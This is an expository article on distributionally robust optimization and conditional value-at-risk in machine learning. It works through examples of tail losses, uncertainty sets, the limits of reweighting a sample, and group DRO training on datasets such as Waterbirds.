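# Distributionally Robust Optimization and CVaR: Training Models on Their Worst Losses

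## What it means to train on the worst losses

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a way to make decisions or train machine-learning models without knowing the exact probabilities of the situations ahead. It minimizes the expected loss under the worst distribution in a chosen set, whereas ordinary methods minimize the expected loss under one assumed distribution. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a risk measure from finance, is the mean of the worst fraction of outcomes, such as the worst 5%. The two ideas developed in different fields, but CVaR is a special case of DRO. Machine-learning researchers use both to try to make a model's rare, severe failures rarer or milder. The most extreme of these are catastrophic failures, which are so harmful that even one in deployment is unacceptable.

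### How a good average can hide a failing minority

A loss is a number that measures how badly a model did on one example. A common choice for models that assign probabilities to labels is the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. The log loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4 when it is 0.02.

Standard training looks for the parameters with the lowest mean loss on the training data. Textbooks call this empirical risk minimization (ERM); "average-loss training" is a plainer name for it. With θ for the model's parameters and n training examples, the objective is

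min over θ of (1/n) · [loss₁(θ) + loss₂(θ) + … + lossₙ(θ)].

Suppose a trained model has these losses on ten examples:

0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 1.9, 4.0

The mean loss over the ten examples is 0.8. Suppose the first eight come from a common group and the last two from a rare one. The common group's mean loss is 0.26 and the rare group's is 2.95, about eleven times as high, which can't be seen from the overall mean. If these are log losses, the model gave the correct label a probability of at least 0.6 on each of the first eight examples, but only 0.15 and 0.02 on the last two.

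Average-loss training can also favor such a model over one with no very large losses. A rival with a loss of 0.9 on every example would be rejected because its mean is worse. Curi, Levy and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning*, describe this as a sacrifice, in which the model has occasional large losses on difficult examples in exchange for a good average. Mansouri (2026), in *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning*, makes the same point about people, that a small average loss can coexist with a large loss on rare or poorly represented subpopulations. Mansouri uses the point to motivate the mathematics and doesn't measure a case.

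Whether the trade is bad depends on what a loss of 4.0 means in practice. In a film recommender, it may mean a dull evening. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) consider a medical treatment policy in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*. The policy has to work on average, but it must also not give any individual patient care that ends in the worst outcome.

Large, overparameterized neural networks have enough parameters to fit every training example, including wrongly labeled ones. Once a model has fitted them all, every training loss is close to zero, and so is the mean of the worst losses or of any other subset. The training losses then can't show whether the model will fail on the rare group, so it has to be tested on new examples.

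### Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

Write α for the tail fraction, the share of worst outcomes that an objective counts. Value-at-risk (VaR) is the threshold that separates the worst α of outcomes from the rest: the smallest number t such that the loss is at most t with probability at least 1 − α. In the example, with α = 0.2, eight of the ten losses are at most 0.5, so the VaR is 0.5. CVaR is the mean of the worst α of outcomes. Here that means the worst two, and (1.9 + 4.0)/2 = 2.95. (Finance papers usually label the same quantities by the confidence level 1 − α, so that their 95% CVaR is the CVaR at α = 0.05. Some call it expected shortfall.)

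In *Expected Shortfall*, Acerbi and Tasche (2001) describe VaR as the minimum loss in the worst cases and CVaR as the expected loss in those cases. They find the minimum a strange thing for a bank to ask about. If the largest loss in the example rises from 4.0 to 40, VaR stays at 0.5, while CVaR rises from 2.95 to 20.95. This alone is a good reason for anyone worried about severe failures to prefer CVaR.

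Many papers define CVaR as the expected loss given that the loss is at least the VaR, which is correct for a continuous distribution but can be wrong for a finite list of losses, because more than a fraction α of them may be at or above the VaR. In the example, three losses are at least 0.5, and their mean is 2.13, whereas the correct CVaR is 2.95. Acerbi and Tasche fix this by counting exactly the worst fraction α of outcomes. When that fraction is not a whole number of examples, the one on the boundary counts in part. At α = 0.25, the tail holds two and a half examples, so CVaR is (4.0 + 1.9 + half of 0.5)/2.5 = 2.46.

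### A formula that avoids sorting

Computing CVaR from its definition means finding the threshold first and averaging afterwards. That is easy for ten fixed numbers and awkward in training, where each change of θ changes the losses and may change which examples belong to the tail. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, a manuscript that appeared in print in 2000, found a way around this:

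CVaR = min over t of { t + (1/α) · E[(loss − t)₊] }

Here E is the expected value, and (x)₊ is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. In the example, only two losses exceed t = 0.5, by 1.4 and 3.5. The average excess over all ten examples is 4.9/10 = 0.49. Dividing by α = 0.2 gives 2.45, and adding t gives 2.95. No other t gives a lower value; for example, t = 0.3 gives 3.1 and t = 3 gives 3.5. Every t from 0.5 to 1.9 gives 2.95, because no loss lies strictly between those two numbers. The lower end of that interval is the VaR.

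The formula works because the sum of its two terms is smallest when t is the VaR. Raising t by a tiny amount increases the first term by that amount and lowers the second by that amount times the probability of a loss above t, divided by α. The two effects cancel when this probability equals α, which happens at the VaR. The second term is then the average distance by which tail losses exceed t, so the sum is the average tail loss. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* that the formula also holds for distributions with jumps, where the conditional-expectation definition fails.

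By Rockafellar and Uryasev's second theorem, minimizing CVaR over the decision is equivalent to minimizing the expression in braces over the decision and t together. A learner can therefore treat t as one more parameter and adjust it alongside θ during training. When the loss is a convex function of θ (roughly bowl-shaped, so that every local minimum is also a global one), the joint problem is convex too. The losses of deep networks are not convex in their parameters, so although the equivalence still holds, training is not guaranteed to reach the best solution.

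### CVaR as a worst case over reweightings

The same number has a second formula, the dual form, and this is the one that connects CVaR to DRO. Let P be the original distribution of examples and let Q be any other distribution that multiplies the probability of each example by at most 1/α. Then

CVaR = max over all such Q of E_Q[loss],

where E_Q is the expected value under Q. In the ten-loss example each example starts with a weight of 0.1, and at α = 0.2 no weight may grow beyond 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. The weights must still add up to 1. The way to make the expected loss as large as possible is to put 0.5 on the loss of 4.0, 0.5 on the loss of 1.9 and nothing on the rest, and 0.5 · 4.0 + 0.5 · 1.9 = 2.95. Changing α changes only the cap:

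| Tail fraction α | Largest weight on one example | CVaR of the ten losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.42 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 2.46 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.95 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 4.00 |

At α = 1, no weight can grow, so CVaR is the plain mean. As α shrinks towards zero, CVaR becomes the largest loss. α therefore sets where training falls between minimizing the average loss and minimizing the worst one.

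The general DRO objective has the same shape:

min over θ of { max over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[loss(θ)] }

The set 𝒬 is the uncertainty set, often called the ambiguity set, and it can be chosen in many ways. Training on CVaR is DRO with 𝒬 defined by CVaR's cap on the weights. Curi and colleagues describe the method as guarding against a specific kind of distribution shift, in which arbitrary parts of the data become up to 1/α times as common.

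One consequence bears directly on minorities. Take any group that makes up at least a fraction α of the population. Looking at that group alone amounts to multiplying its members' weights by one over the group's share, which is at most 1/α, and dropping everyone else. That is a permitted Q. So the group's mean loss cannot exceed the CVaR, and this is true of every group of that size at once, including groups that nobody has identified or labeled. A model with a low CVaR at α = 0.2 cannot be failing any fifth of the population badly on average. (It can still fail a twentieth.)

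Under this formula, Q can only multiply the probabilities in P, so a kind of failure that never occurs in the training data keeps a weight of zero at every α, however disastrous it would be. Löhr and colleagues raise the related worry that, although CVaR protects against bad outcomes under a fixed distribution, a learner with little data may have that distribution wrong, especially in the tail.

Tail training also changes what a model's probabilities mean. Löhr and colleagues work through a case with two possible labels whose true probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. Under average log loss, the best prediction is the true probabilities. If only the part of the loss above a threshold of 0.5 counts, the best prediction becomes roughly 0.61 and 0.39. This shift follows from the dual form. If this case were the entire problem, a threshold of 0.5 would correspond to an α of about 0.51, and the worst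 permitted reweighting would raise the rarer label's probability from 0.2 to 0.2/0.51, or about 0.39. Predicting the reweighted probabilities is sensible as insurance, but a user who reads the 0.39 as a frequency will be misled.

### Coherence, and why VaR lacks it

In the late 1990s VaR was the standard risk measure at banks. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, then asked what properties any sensible measure of risk should have, and proposed four. Stated for losses, they are:

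- Monotonicity: if one position loses at least as much as another in every situation, its risk is at least as high.
- Translation invariance: adding a certain loss of c raises the risk by c.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling a position doubles its risk.
- Subadditivity: the risk of two positions held together is at most the sum of their separate risks.

A measure with all four properties is coherent. CVaR is coherent, but VaR is not, because it fails subadditivity. Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori (2001) show this with bonds in *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management*. In a simple version of their example, two bonds default independently, each with probability 4%, and a default costs 100. At α = 0.05, each bond has a VaR of zero because its chance of loss is below 5%. The chance that at least one defaults is 7.84%, which is above 5%, so the pair has a VaR of 100 even though the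 separate VaRs add up to zero. CVaR is 80 for each bond and about 103 for the pair, which is less than the separate total of 160.

How much this matters in practice is debatable. *Subadditivity re–examined*, a discussion paper from the Financial Markets Group, found through theory and simulation that VaR is subadditive in most practical applications, and concluded that coherence alone is no reason to adopt a more complicated measure. That may well be right for a bank's trading book. For training models, the stronger objections to VaR are that it does not measure how large the losses in the tail are and that it is hard to minimize. Rockafellar and Uryasev point to earlier studies in which VaR, calculated from a list of scenarios, had many local minima and maxima as the portfolio varied. Subadditivity and positive homogeneity together imply convexity, so a coherent measure does not add such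 local minima and maxima to a convex problem.

Coherence also links risk measures to DRO. In their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) recount a theorem that, under a mild technical condition, every coherent risk measure equals a worst-case expected value over some set of distributions. Choosing a coherent measure is therefore mathematically much the same as choosing an uncertainty set.

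### From inventories and portfolios to machine learning

DRO is older than CVaR. In their 2019 review, *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Rahimian and Mehrotra credit Herbert Scarf with arguably the first use of DRO, in 1958. Scarf considered a newsvendor who must order stock before seeing demand and knows only its mean and variance. His solution was the order with the highest expected profit under the worst demand distribution with that mean and variance. Kuhn and colleagues place DRO between stochastic programming and robust optimization. Stochastic programming assumes a known distribution, and its solutions can perform badly when that assumption is wrong. Robust optimization, which goes back to Allen Soyster's 1973 work, drops probabilities and prepares for the worst single outcome in a set, which often makes it too cautious to be useful.

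Scarf's kind of set admits every distribution with the right mean and variance, including some that plentiful data would rule out. In *Robust Solutions of Optimization Problems Affected by Uncertain Probabilities* (2011, published in *Management Science* in 2013), Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues built the set from data instead. It contains all probability vectors within a fixed statistical distance of the observed frequencies, and a confidence level, such as 95%, determines the distance. They showed that a computer can solve the resulting linear problems efficiently for most of the usual distances, and they tried the method on an investment problem and a newsvendor problem with several products.

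Their set differs from CVaR's in purpose as well as shape. It represents uncertainty about the true probabilities, so it shrinks as data accumulate, and with enough data the robust solution approaches the ordinary one. CVaR's cap of 1/α does not change with more data. A modeler who sets α to 0.05 wants the worst 5% of cases to go well even if the probabilities are known exactly. Machine-learning papers use DRO for both purposes and do not always distinguish between them.

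CVaR optimization began with investment portfolios. Rockafellar and Uryasev tested their formula on a mix of the S&P 500, long-term US government bonds and small-cap stocks, with a required mean return of 1.1% a month. They modeled returns as normally distributed. In that case, when the return requirement binds, the portfolio with the lowest CVaR is also the one with the lowest variance, so they could check their result against a known answer. A tail objective therefore adds nothing over minimizing variance when losses are normal and their mean is fixed, but it matters when losses are lopsided, with many small values and a few enormous ones.

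Machine learning researchers adopted CVaR gradually, and sometimes used it without recognizing it. Curi and colleagues trace its use to a variant of the support vector machine (a classifier that separates two classes with a boundary) from 2000, which other researchers recognized as a form of CVaR minimization only in 2016. A 2017 method that trained on the average of the k largest losses also minimized CVaR, under another name. Mansouri dates explicit CVaR formulations of learning to at least 2009, and cites work from 2018 that used DRO to help minority groups without demographic labels. In 2026, Löhr and colleagues called CVaR a common metric in risk-averse machine learning, with uses in fairness and reinforcement learning.

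### When decisions come in sequence

In reinforcement learning, a model called an agent learns by acting, usually in a setting described as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state and takes an action. It then receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. One run from start to finish is an episode, and its total reward is the return. Standard reinforcement learning seeks the policy with the highest expected return, which is the same as minimizing the average loss when the loss is the negative of the return.

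Higher returns are better, so the bad tail is now the low end. Suppose that one policy returns 10 in every episode, while another returns 12 in 95% of episodes and −20 in the remaining 5%. The second has the higher mean, 10.4, so standard training would select it. But in its worst 5% of episodes it averages −20, while the first still averages 10. Such problems are harder than the ten-loss example, partly because changing the policy changes which states the agent reaches, and therefore the data. Risk also unfolds over time, so a designer has to decide whether to apply CVaR once, to the return of the whole episode (static CVaR), or again at every step, to the risk of what remains (nested CVaR).

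## Choosing which shifted distributions to train against

DRO prepares a model only for the distributions in the uncertainty set. The set must be large enough to include the shift that later occurs, but a set that is too large lowers accuracy by guarding against shifts that never happen. Machine-learning researchers mostly choose among mixtures of known groups, divergence balls and Wasserstein balls. Group mixtures and divergence balls reweight the training examples, while Wasserstein balls change the examples themselves. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) still treats divergence and Wasserstein balls as the canonical sets built from a distance between distributions.

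| Uncertainty set | What the user must supply | Shifts it covers | When it is too pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtures of known groups | A group label for each training example | Changes in how common the groups are | One group is hard for any model, or will never make up most of the population |
| Divergence ball | A divergence and a radius (for CVaR, only α) | Any reweighting within the radius, whether or not it follows real groups | The worst reweighting gathers unrelated errors that no real shift would bring together |
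| Wasserstein ball | A distance between data points, and a radius | Changes to the examples, including ones that nobody has observed | The ball includes impossible examples, or the objective looks far into the tail |

### Mixtures of known groups

Suppose that every training example has a group label, such as the hospital that a scan came from. With K groups, let P₁, …, P_K be the distributions within the groups. The uncertainty set contains every mixture

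Q = w₁P₁ + … + w_K P_K,

where the weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. The expected loss under Q is the same weighted average of the groups' mean losses. A weighted average never exceeds its largest term, and it equals that term when all the weight is there, so the worst mixture is simply the worst group. In the ten-loss example, that is the rare group, so the group DRO objective is 2.95.

This protects a model if one hospital comes to supply most of the scans. It doesn't protect the model if that hospital buys a new scanner, because the scans within the group then change. A group's mean loss can also hide a subgroup on which the model fails, the same problem that the overall mean has with groups.

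The set can also be too pessimistic, because it includes a distribution in which the rarest group is the entire population. If one hospital's scans are so blurred that no model could read them, that group's loss stays the highest however the model is trained, so the objective doesn't depend on the other groups' losses.

### Divergence balls

A user without group labels can instead limit how far the weights may move overall. Let pᵢ be the original probability of example i and qᵢ its new one. A divergence adds up a penalty on the ratio between them:

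D(q, p) = p₁·φ(q₁/p₁) + … + pₙ·φ(qₙ/pₙ)

The function φ is convex and equals zero at a ratio of 1, so leaving the weights alone costs nothing. The ball of radius ρ contains every q with D(q, p) ≤ ρ. For a ratio s, common choices are:

- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: φ(s) = s·ln s − s + 1.
- Chi-square divergence: φ(s) = (s − 1)².
- Likelihood-ratio bound: φ(s) = 0 if s is at most 1/α, and infinity otherwise.

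The likelihood-ratio bound is CVaR's cap on the weights. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, treat CVaR and the chi-square ball as cases of one general formula. (They halve the chi-square penalty, so their radii are half of those used here.)

The worst-case weights depend on the examples only through their losses. For smooth divergences, *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) derives the worst-case weight as the original weight times an increasing function of the loss, determined by φ. This function is exponential for KL and a straight line cut off at zero for chi-square. For CVaR, the function jumps from zero to 1/α at the VaR.

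The difference is easy to see on the ten losses. Each radius below is just large enough for the ball to contain every group that makes up a fifth of the data:

| Uncertainty set | Weight on the loss of 4.0 | Weight on the loss of 1.9 | Weight on the other eight | Worst-case mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 2.95 |
| Chi-square ball, ρ = 4 | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 3.15 |
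| KL ball, ρ = ln 5 ≈ 1.61 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 3.55 |

The worst-case distribution in the KL ball puts 85% of its weight on a single example. That may suit someone who fears the worst outcome, but it is a bad choice if the example is mislabeled.

The attraction of these sets is that they cover groups nobody has labeled. The cap on CVaR's weights already gave this result: if α is at most the smallest group's share, each group on its own is a permitted reweighting. So is every mixture of the groups, which means that

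worst-group loss ≤ CVaR.

The groups may overlap. In the ten-loss example, the rare group has a share of 0.2 and an average loss of 2.95. At α = 0.2, the bound is exact because the group consists of the two worst examples. At α = 0.1, CVaR is 4.00, a valid but loose bound. At α = 0.5, CVaR is only 1.42, so it does not bound the rare group's loss.

*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) adds that, at a suitable radius, the chi-square worst case is at least as high as CVaR, so it also bounds the worst group's loss. The paper's radius, in the convention used here, is (1/α − 1)², or 16 at α = 0.2. On ten examples, a ball that large lets all the weight fall on one of them, and the bound rises to 4.0. A radius of 1/α − 1 is enough, because if no ratio exceeds 1/α, the mean squared ratio is at most 1/α, and the chi-square divergence is that mean minus 1.

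### What a divergence ball does to a classifier

These bounds hold for whatever loss the objective uses, but people who use a classifier mostly care about how often it is wrong. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) proved that a divergence ball helps much less with errors than one would expect.

Under the 0–1 loss, every error has a loss of 1 and every correct prediction a loss of 0, so some worst-case reweighting gives all errors one common ratio and all correct predictions another. The worst-case expected loss, which Hu and colleagues call the adversarial risk, then depends on how many errors there are and not on who suffers them. It rises with the error rate until it reaches 1, where the ball is large enough to put all the weight on errors, and stays at 1 for every higher error rate. Below 1, ranking classifiers by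 adversarial risk is therefore the same as ranking them by average error.

For a classifier with error rate e, the worst-case error rate under the chi-square version is e + √(ρ·e·(1 − e)), as long as this is below 1. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) gives a simpler formula for CVaR, the smaller of 1 and e/α.

Suppose classifier A misclassifies every member of a minority that makes up 5% of the population, and no one else. Classifier B misclassifies 10% of people, spread evenly across the population. At a chi-square radius of 1, the adversarial risk is 0.27 for A and 0.40 for B. At α = 0.2, CVaR is 0.25 for A and 0.50 for B. Minimizing either objective would select A, even though it is wrong about the entire minority.

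Lowering α to 0.05, as the worst-group bound requires, doesn't help, because both classifiers then have a CVaR of 1. The bound still holds for B, whose worst-group error is only 0.1. But CVaR's set also contains "groups" made up entirely of people B misclassifies, and CVaR doesn't distinguish them from the other groups in the set.

Training uses a surrogate such as the log loss because the 0–1 loss is flat almost everywhere and so gives no gradient to follow. Hu and colleagues considered an idealized case in which the model can represent any function and the training distribution is known exactly. In that case, with a smooth φ and any of the usual surrogates (logistic, hinge, exponential or cross-entropy), a classifier trained with DRO predicts the same labels as the classifier with the lowest average error, except possibly on inputs to which the worst-case distribution gives no weight.

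The earlier case of two labels with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 works the same way. Tail training moved the prediction for the rarer label from 0.2 to 0.39. A smaller α would move it to 0.5 but no further, so the model becomes less confident but never gives the rarer label the higher probability.

Their third theorem drops the idealizations but covers only models with a single numerical output, as in binary classification. Every stationary point of DRO training (a setting of the parameters where the gradient is zero) is also a stationary point of average-loss training with a steeper loss. A steeper loss has a slope equal to the original slope times a nondecreasing function of the original loss. For instance, the exponential loss is steeper than the logistic loss. The result holds because DRO weights each example's gradient by a function of its loss, and that function can be built into the loss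 itself. Under a mild condition, which always holds for KL, a steeper version of a convex surrogate is also a legitimate surrogate for the 0–1 loss. DRO therefore in effect replaces one surrogate with another that reacts more strongly to outliers.

DRO can still change a real classifier, because a model of limited size can end up with a different decision boundary under a steeper loss. The new boundary may happen to help a minority, but nothing in the objective specifically favors boundaries that do. In regression, training and testing use the same loss, so DRO can provide real protection, although outliers may distort the result badly.

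One exception is a classifier that picks one of several models at random for each prediction. If five models have an average error of 10% and no two misclassify the same example, picking among them at random keeps the average error at 10%, but no example has an expected loss above 0.2. CVaR at α = 0.1 is then 0.2, whereas it is 1 for a single model with the same error rate. Zhai and colleagues, who found this exception, built such ensembles by boosting, which trains each new model on a reweighting of the data, and reported better tail performance than single models on four benchmark datasets.

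Whether randomizing helps depends on the use. A creditworthy loan applicant whom a single model would certainly reject now has at least a four-in-five chance of approval. But the expected number of errors is the same, so randomizing doesn't help if every error is a disaster.

### Adding structure to the shift

Hu and colleagues blamed the reweighting's freedom to treat any two examples differently. In their fix, the user sorts the training examples into categories, and all examples in a category must share the same ratio. The resulting set consists of group mixtures, and the divergence ball limits only how far the category shares may move from their original values. They suggest grouping by class label, by finer subcategories, or by when and where the data were collected.

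With a chi-square ball of moderate radius, the objective becomes

average loss + √ρ · (standard deviation of the category losses),

where larger categories count for more in the standard deviation. This reverses the choice between classifiers A and B. With the minority and the majority as the categories and ρ = 1, A still scores 0.27. B has the same error rate in both categories, so its standard deviation is zero and it scores 0.10.

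They tested the structured version with linear classifiers on eight datasets, using a KL ball of radius 0.5. They measured error under the worst permitted change in class shares on all eight datasets and in subcategory shares on four, which gave twelve comparisons. Ordinary divergence-ball DRO did worse than average-loss training in nine of them. The structured version did better than average-loss training in eleven and tied in the other.

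The structured version reduced worst-case error but raised average error. On a dataset of letters with shifting class shares, worst-case error was 36.6% for average-loss training, 34.7% for ordinary DRO and 22.5% for the structured version, but average error rose from 14.3% to 19.3%. With shifting subcategories, the structured version cut worst-case error on the same dataset from 52.1% to 43.0%, while average error rose from 17.5% to 34.2%. The test conditions were also favorable, because the models were tested on the same shift that the user had specified for training. The structured version does not offer the same protection to a minority that cuts across the chosen categories.

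### The support limit

All of these methods reweight a sample, so the limit already noted for CVaR applies to them too. Anything missing from the sample keeps a weight of zero, because any ratio times zero is zero. No choice of groups, divergence or radius can extend the sample's support (roughly, the set of outcomes with positive probability). The worst-case expected loss therefore depends only on the losses on the N training examples. If two models behave identically on those examples but one fails disastrously on an input the sample lacks, their DRO objectives are still equal at every α and every radius. If training does find the safe model, something else is responsible, such as how the model generalizes from similar examples.

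KL and chi-square balls rule out unseen outcomes because their penalties grow faster than the probability ratio, so putting any probability on such an outcome makes the divergence infinite. Kuhn and colleagues point out that some other divergences, including total variation, allow unseen outcomes unless the user excludes them. Allowing them helps little, though. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, examine one such divergence, the Burg entropy. Under it, the probability that may move to an unseen outcome depends only on the radius, not on how extreme the outcome is, so the objective guards against the worst conceivable input, even one that could never occur.

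Some numbers show how much the limit matters. Suppose a failure has a probability of one in a million per case, and the training set has 100,000 independent examples. The chance that the sample misses it is

(1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.905.

About 90% of the time, the failure has no weight. It would take about three million examples to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

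Suppose the failure does appear once. By the formula in Levy and colleagues, CVaR caps the weight of each example at 1/(αN). With α = 0.01 and N = 100,000, the cap is 0.001, a hundred times the example's weight in average-loss training. The other 999 examples in the tail still get 0.999 of the weight. If their losses average 5, the failure needs a loss of about 5,000 to count as much as all of them together. Log losses don't get that high in practice. A model that gives the correct label a probability of one in a million has a log loss of only 13.8. Unless someone has designed the loss to reflect the harm, CVaR treats a catastrophe in the sample like any other hard example.

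Other settings allow more weight on a single example. A chi-square ball large enough to cover every 1% group would allow about 0.03. Setting α to 0.00001 would allow a weight of 1, but the objective would then be the loss on whichever example is currently worst, and the other 99,999 would get no weight.

The ball around the population differs from the ball around the sample. The population distribution includes the failure, and population CVaR at α = 0.01 can give it a weight of 0.000001/0.01 = 0.0001. A theorem about the population ball can therefore correctly guarantee some protection against the failure. But training uses only one sample, in which the failure's weight is zero nine times in ten and 0.001 or more otherwise, even though the average across samples is the correct 0.0001. The population ball has a similar limit: if deployment brings a situation that had no chance of occurring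 in the original population, no reweighting of that population includes it.

### Moving the data points

A Wasserstein ball avoids the support limit because it allows probability to move to points outside the data. Kuhn and colleagues compare two distributions to two piles of sand. The 1-Wasserstein distance, the simplest version, is the smallest average distance the sand must travel to turn one pile into the other. The ball of radius ε contains every distribution within distance ε of the data. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) notes that the method reduces to the sample average when the radius is zero. Once the radius reaches the largest distance between any two possible points, the method becomes pure worst-case optimization.

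Between those extremes, a shifted distribution can put a limited amount of probability on a failure that is missing from the sample. Moving probability m over a distance d uses m·d of the budget ε. With ε = 0.01, a failure at distance 5 from the data can get a probability of up to 0.002.

Gao and Kleywegt worked out what the worst-case distribution looks like when one exists. Each data point moves to a location that maximizes its loss minus a penalty for the distance moved, with the same penalty rate for all points. At most one point has to be split between two locations to use up the allowed movement exactly.

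They also give an example in which a KL ball fails because KL divergence ignores how far apart gray levels are. A decision maker has the histogram of gray levels from a picture taken by a camera that loses contrast, and wants a ball around it that includes the true image. The true image is farther away in KL divergence (5.05) than a uselessly dark one (2.33), so any KL ball that includes the true image also includes the dark one. The Wasserstein distance is 30.7 to the true image and 84.0 to the dark one. KL divergence compares how common each gray level is in the two images, and treats a slightly lighter gray as no closer than white. Wasserstein distance measures how far each pixel's gray level has moved.

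For many simple models, the result is less exotic than it sounds. Kuhn and colleagues explain that the worst-case mean loss over a 1-Wasserstein ball is at most

average loss + ε · (the steepest rate at which the loss changes with the data),

and that this bound is exact for logistic regression and many other linear prediction models. DRO then amounts to average-loss training with a penalty on sensitivity. Such a penalty may make unseen failures milder, but it does nothing to locate them.

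Wasserstein balls can also be too pessimistic. In the portfolio problems that Kuhn and colleagues describe, the best choice approaches an equal split among all assets as the radius grows, regardless of the data.

The problem is worse when the objective is itself a tail measure. If each data point is just a loss and the average shift across the data is limited to ε, CVaR rises most when the whole shift goes to the worst fraction α, which moves up by ε/α. With ε = 0.01, this adds 0.2 to CVaR at α = 0.05 but 100 at α = 0.0001. *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (Deo, 2025) proves a general version. As α shrinks, the worst-case CVaR over a Wasserstein ball grows like a higher power of the original CVaR if the losses have a power-law tail, and faster than any power if the tail is lighter. Chi-square balls also inflate tail risk, though for light tails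 the guaranteed inflation is only a constant factor. Deo's alternative builds the ball around a tail extrapolated from less extreme data.

The choice of distance is a deeper difficulty. Computing the loss at a moved point requires the correct label there. The usual assumption is that a point keeps its label when it moves, which is true only if the distance is small between inputs that should have the same label and large between inputs that shouldn't.

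Pixel distance doesn't generally track whether two images should have the same label. Shifting a handwritten 3 sideways changes many pixels but leaves it a 3, while closing its two gaps changes few pixels and makes it an 8. A ball wide enough to include the shifted 3 also includes the 8, still labeled as a 3, so the model trains on a false label. Similarly, adding the word "not" to an instruction is a small edit that reverses the correct response.

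Very small radii are safer. Hu and colleagues note that Wasserstein DRO can make classifiers robust to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause an error. But a rare disaster may not be a slight alteration of any training example. To include it without also including mislabeled nonsense, the user needs a distance that already reflects which changes matter, and users are likely to lack that knowledge for unfamiliar failures.

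### Simulating the missing cases

Another option is to generate the rare cases. Suppose a driving system fails only when the road is wet, the sun is low and the lane markings are worn. If each condition has a probability of 1% and they are independent, all three occur together one time in a million. A simulator that sets each condition independently in half its runs produces the combination in about one run out of eight, or about 12,500 times in 100,000 runs. Tail training then has many examples to learn from, provided that the simulated failures resemble real ones.

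This large gain comes entirely from knowing which three conditions to vary. The designers have replaced one starting distribution with another, and the support limit still applies. If nobody thought of worn lane markings, every simulated road has fresh ones. Failures caused by worn markings then have zero probability in the simulator, and reweighting the simulated runs can't raise it.

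## Training on the worst of several known groups

When every training example carries a group label, group DRO can minimize the loss of the worst group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, gave a method for training deep networks this way. They also found that the method often brought no improvement on large networks unless they kept the network from fitting its training data perfectly.

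### Groups built from a label and a shortcut

Sagawa and colleagues wanted to remove failures caused by spurious correlations, in which a feature goes along with the label in most training examples but doesn't determine it. A model that relies on such a feature does well on average but badly on examples where the feature points to the wrong label. They therefore made one group for each combination of a label and a spurious attribute, and ran experiments on three datasets.

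They built the Waterbirds dataset by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land, so only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land.

The groups have to combine the type of bird with the background. If the groups were defined by background alone, a model that ignored the bird and predicted the label from the background would still be right on about 98% of the land images and 85% of the water images, so the accuracy on neither group would reveal the problem. With all four combinations as groups, the same model scores 0% on waterbirds on land.

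CelebA is a set of celebrity photographs. The task is to tell blond hair from dark hair, and the spurious attribute is gender. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. MultiNLI is a set of sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Because of how crowd workers wrote the sentences, words such as "never" and "nothing" are much more common in contradictions. The three labels, each with and without a negation word, give six groups. The smallest group is entailed sentences with a negation word, with 1,521 of the 206,175 examples.

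The procedure needs group labels for the training data and, in practice, for the validation data used to choose settings. It doesn't need them at test time, because the model never receives the group as an input.

### The training procedure

Write L_g(θ) for the mean training loss of group g. With K groups and mixture weights w₁, …, w_K, the objective is

min over θ of { max over w of [w₁·L₁(θ) + … + w_K·L_K(θ)] }.

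The inner maximum puts all the weight on the worst group, so an obvious method is to train only on whichever group is currently worst. An earlier algorithm picked its group in this way at each step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their own procedure changes the weights gradually:

1. Give every group the same weight, 1/K.
2. Draw training examples, with the same chance for every group, and compute each group's loss.
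3. Multiply each group's weight by exp(η · its loss), where η is a step size.
4. Divide the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to 1.
5. Compute the gradient of the weighted loss and move θ a small step against it. Then return to step 2.

Steps 3 and 4 are an exponentiated gradient update. The gradient of the objective with respect to a group's weight is that group's loss, and the exponential keeps every weight positive. The basic algorithm processes one example from one random group at a time, but the experiments used batches.

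If two groups each have a weight of 0.5, their losses are 0.2 and 1.2, and η is 1, then the new weights before rescaling are 0.5·e^0.2 ≈ 0.61 and 0.5·e^1.2 ≈ 1.66. Dividing by their sum, 2.27, gives about 0.27 and 0.73. The next update to θ therefore weights the second group's gradient almost three times as heavily as the first's.

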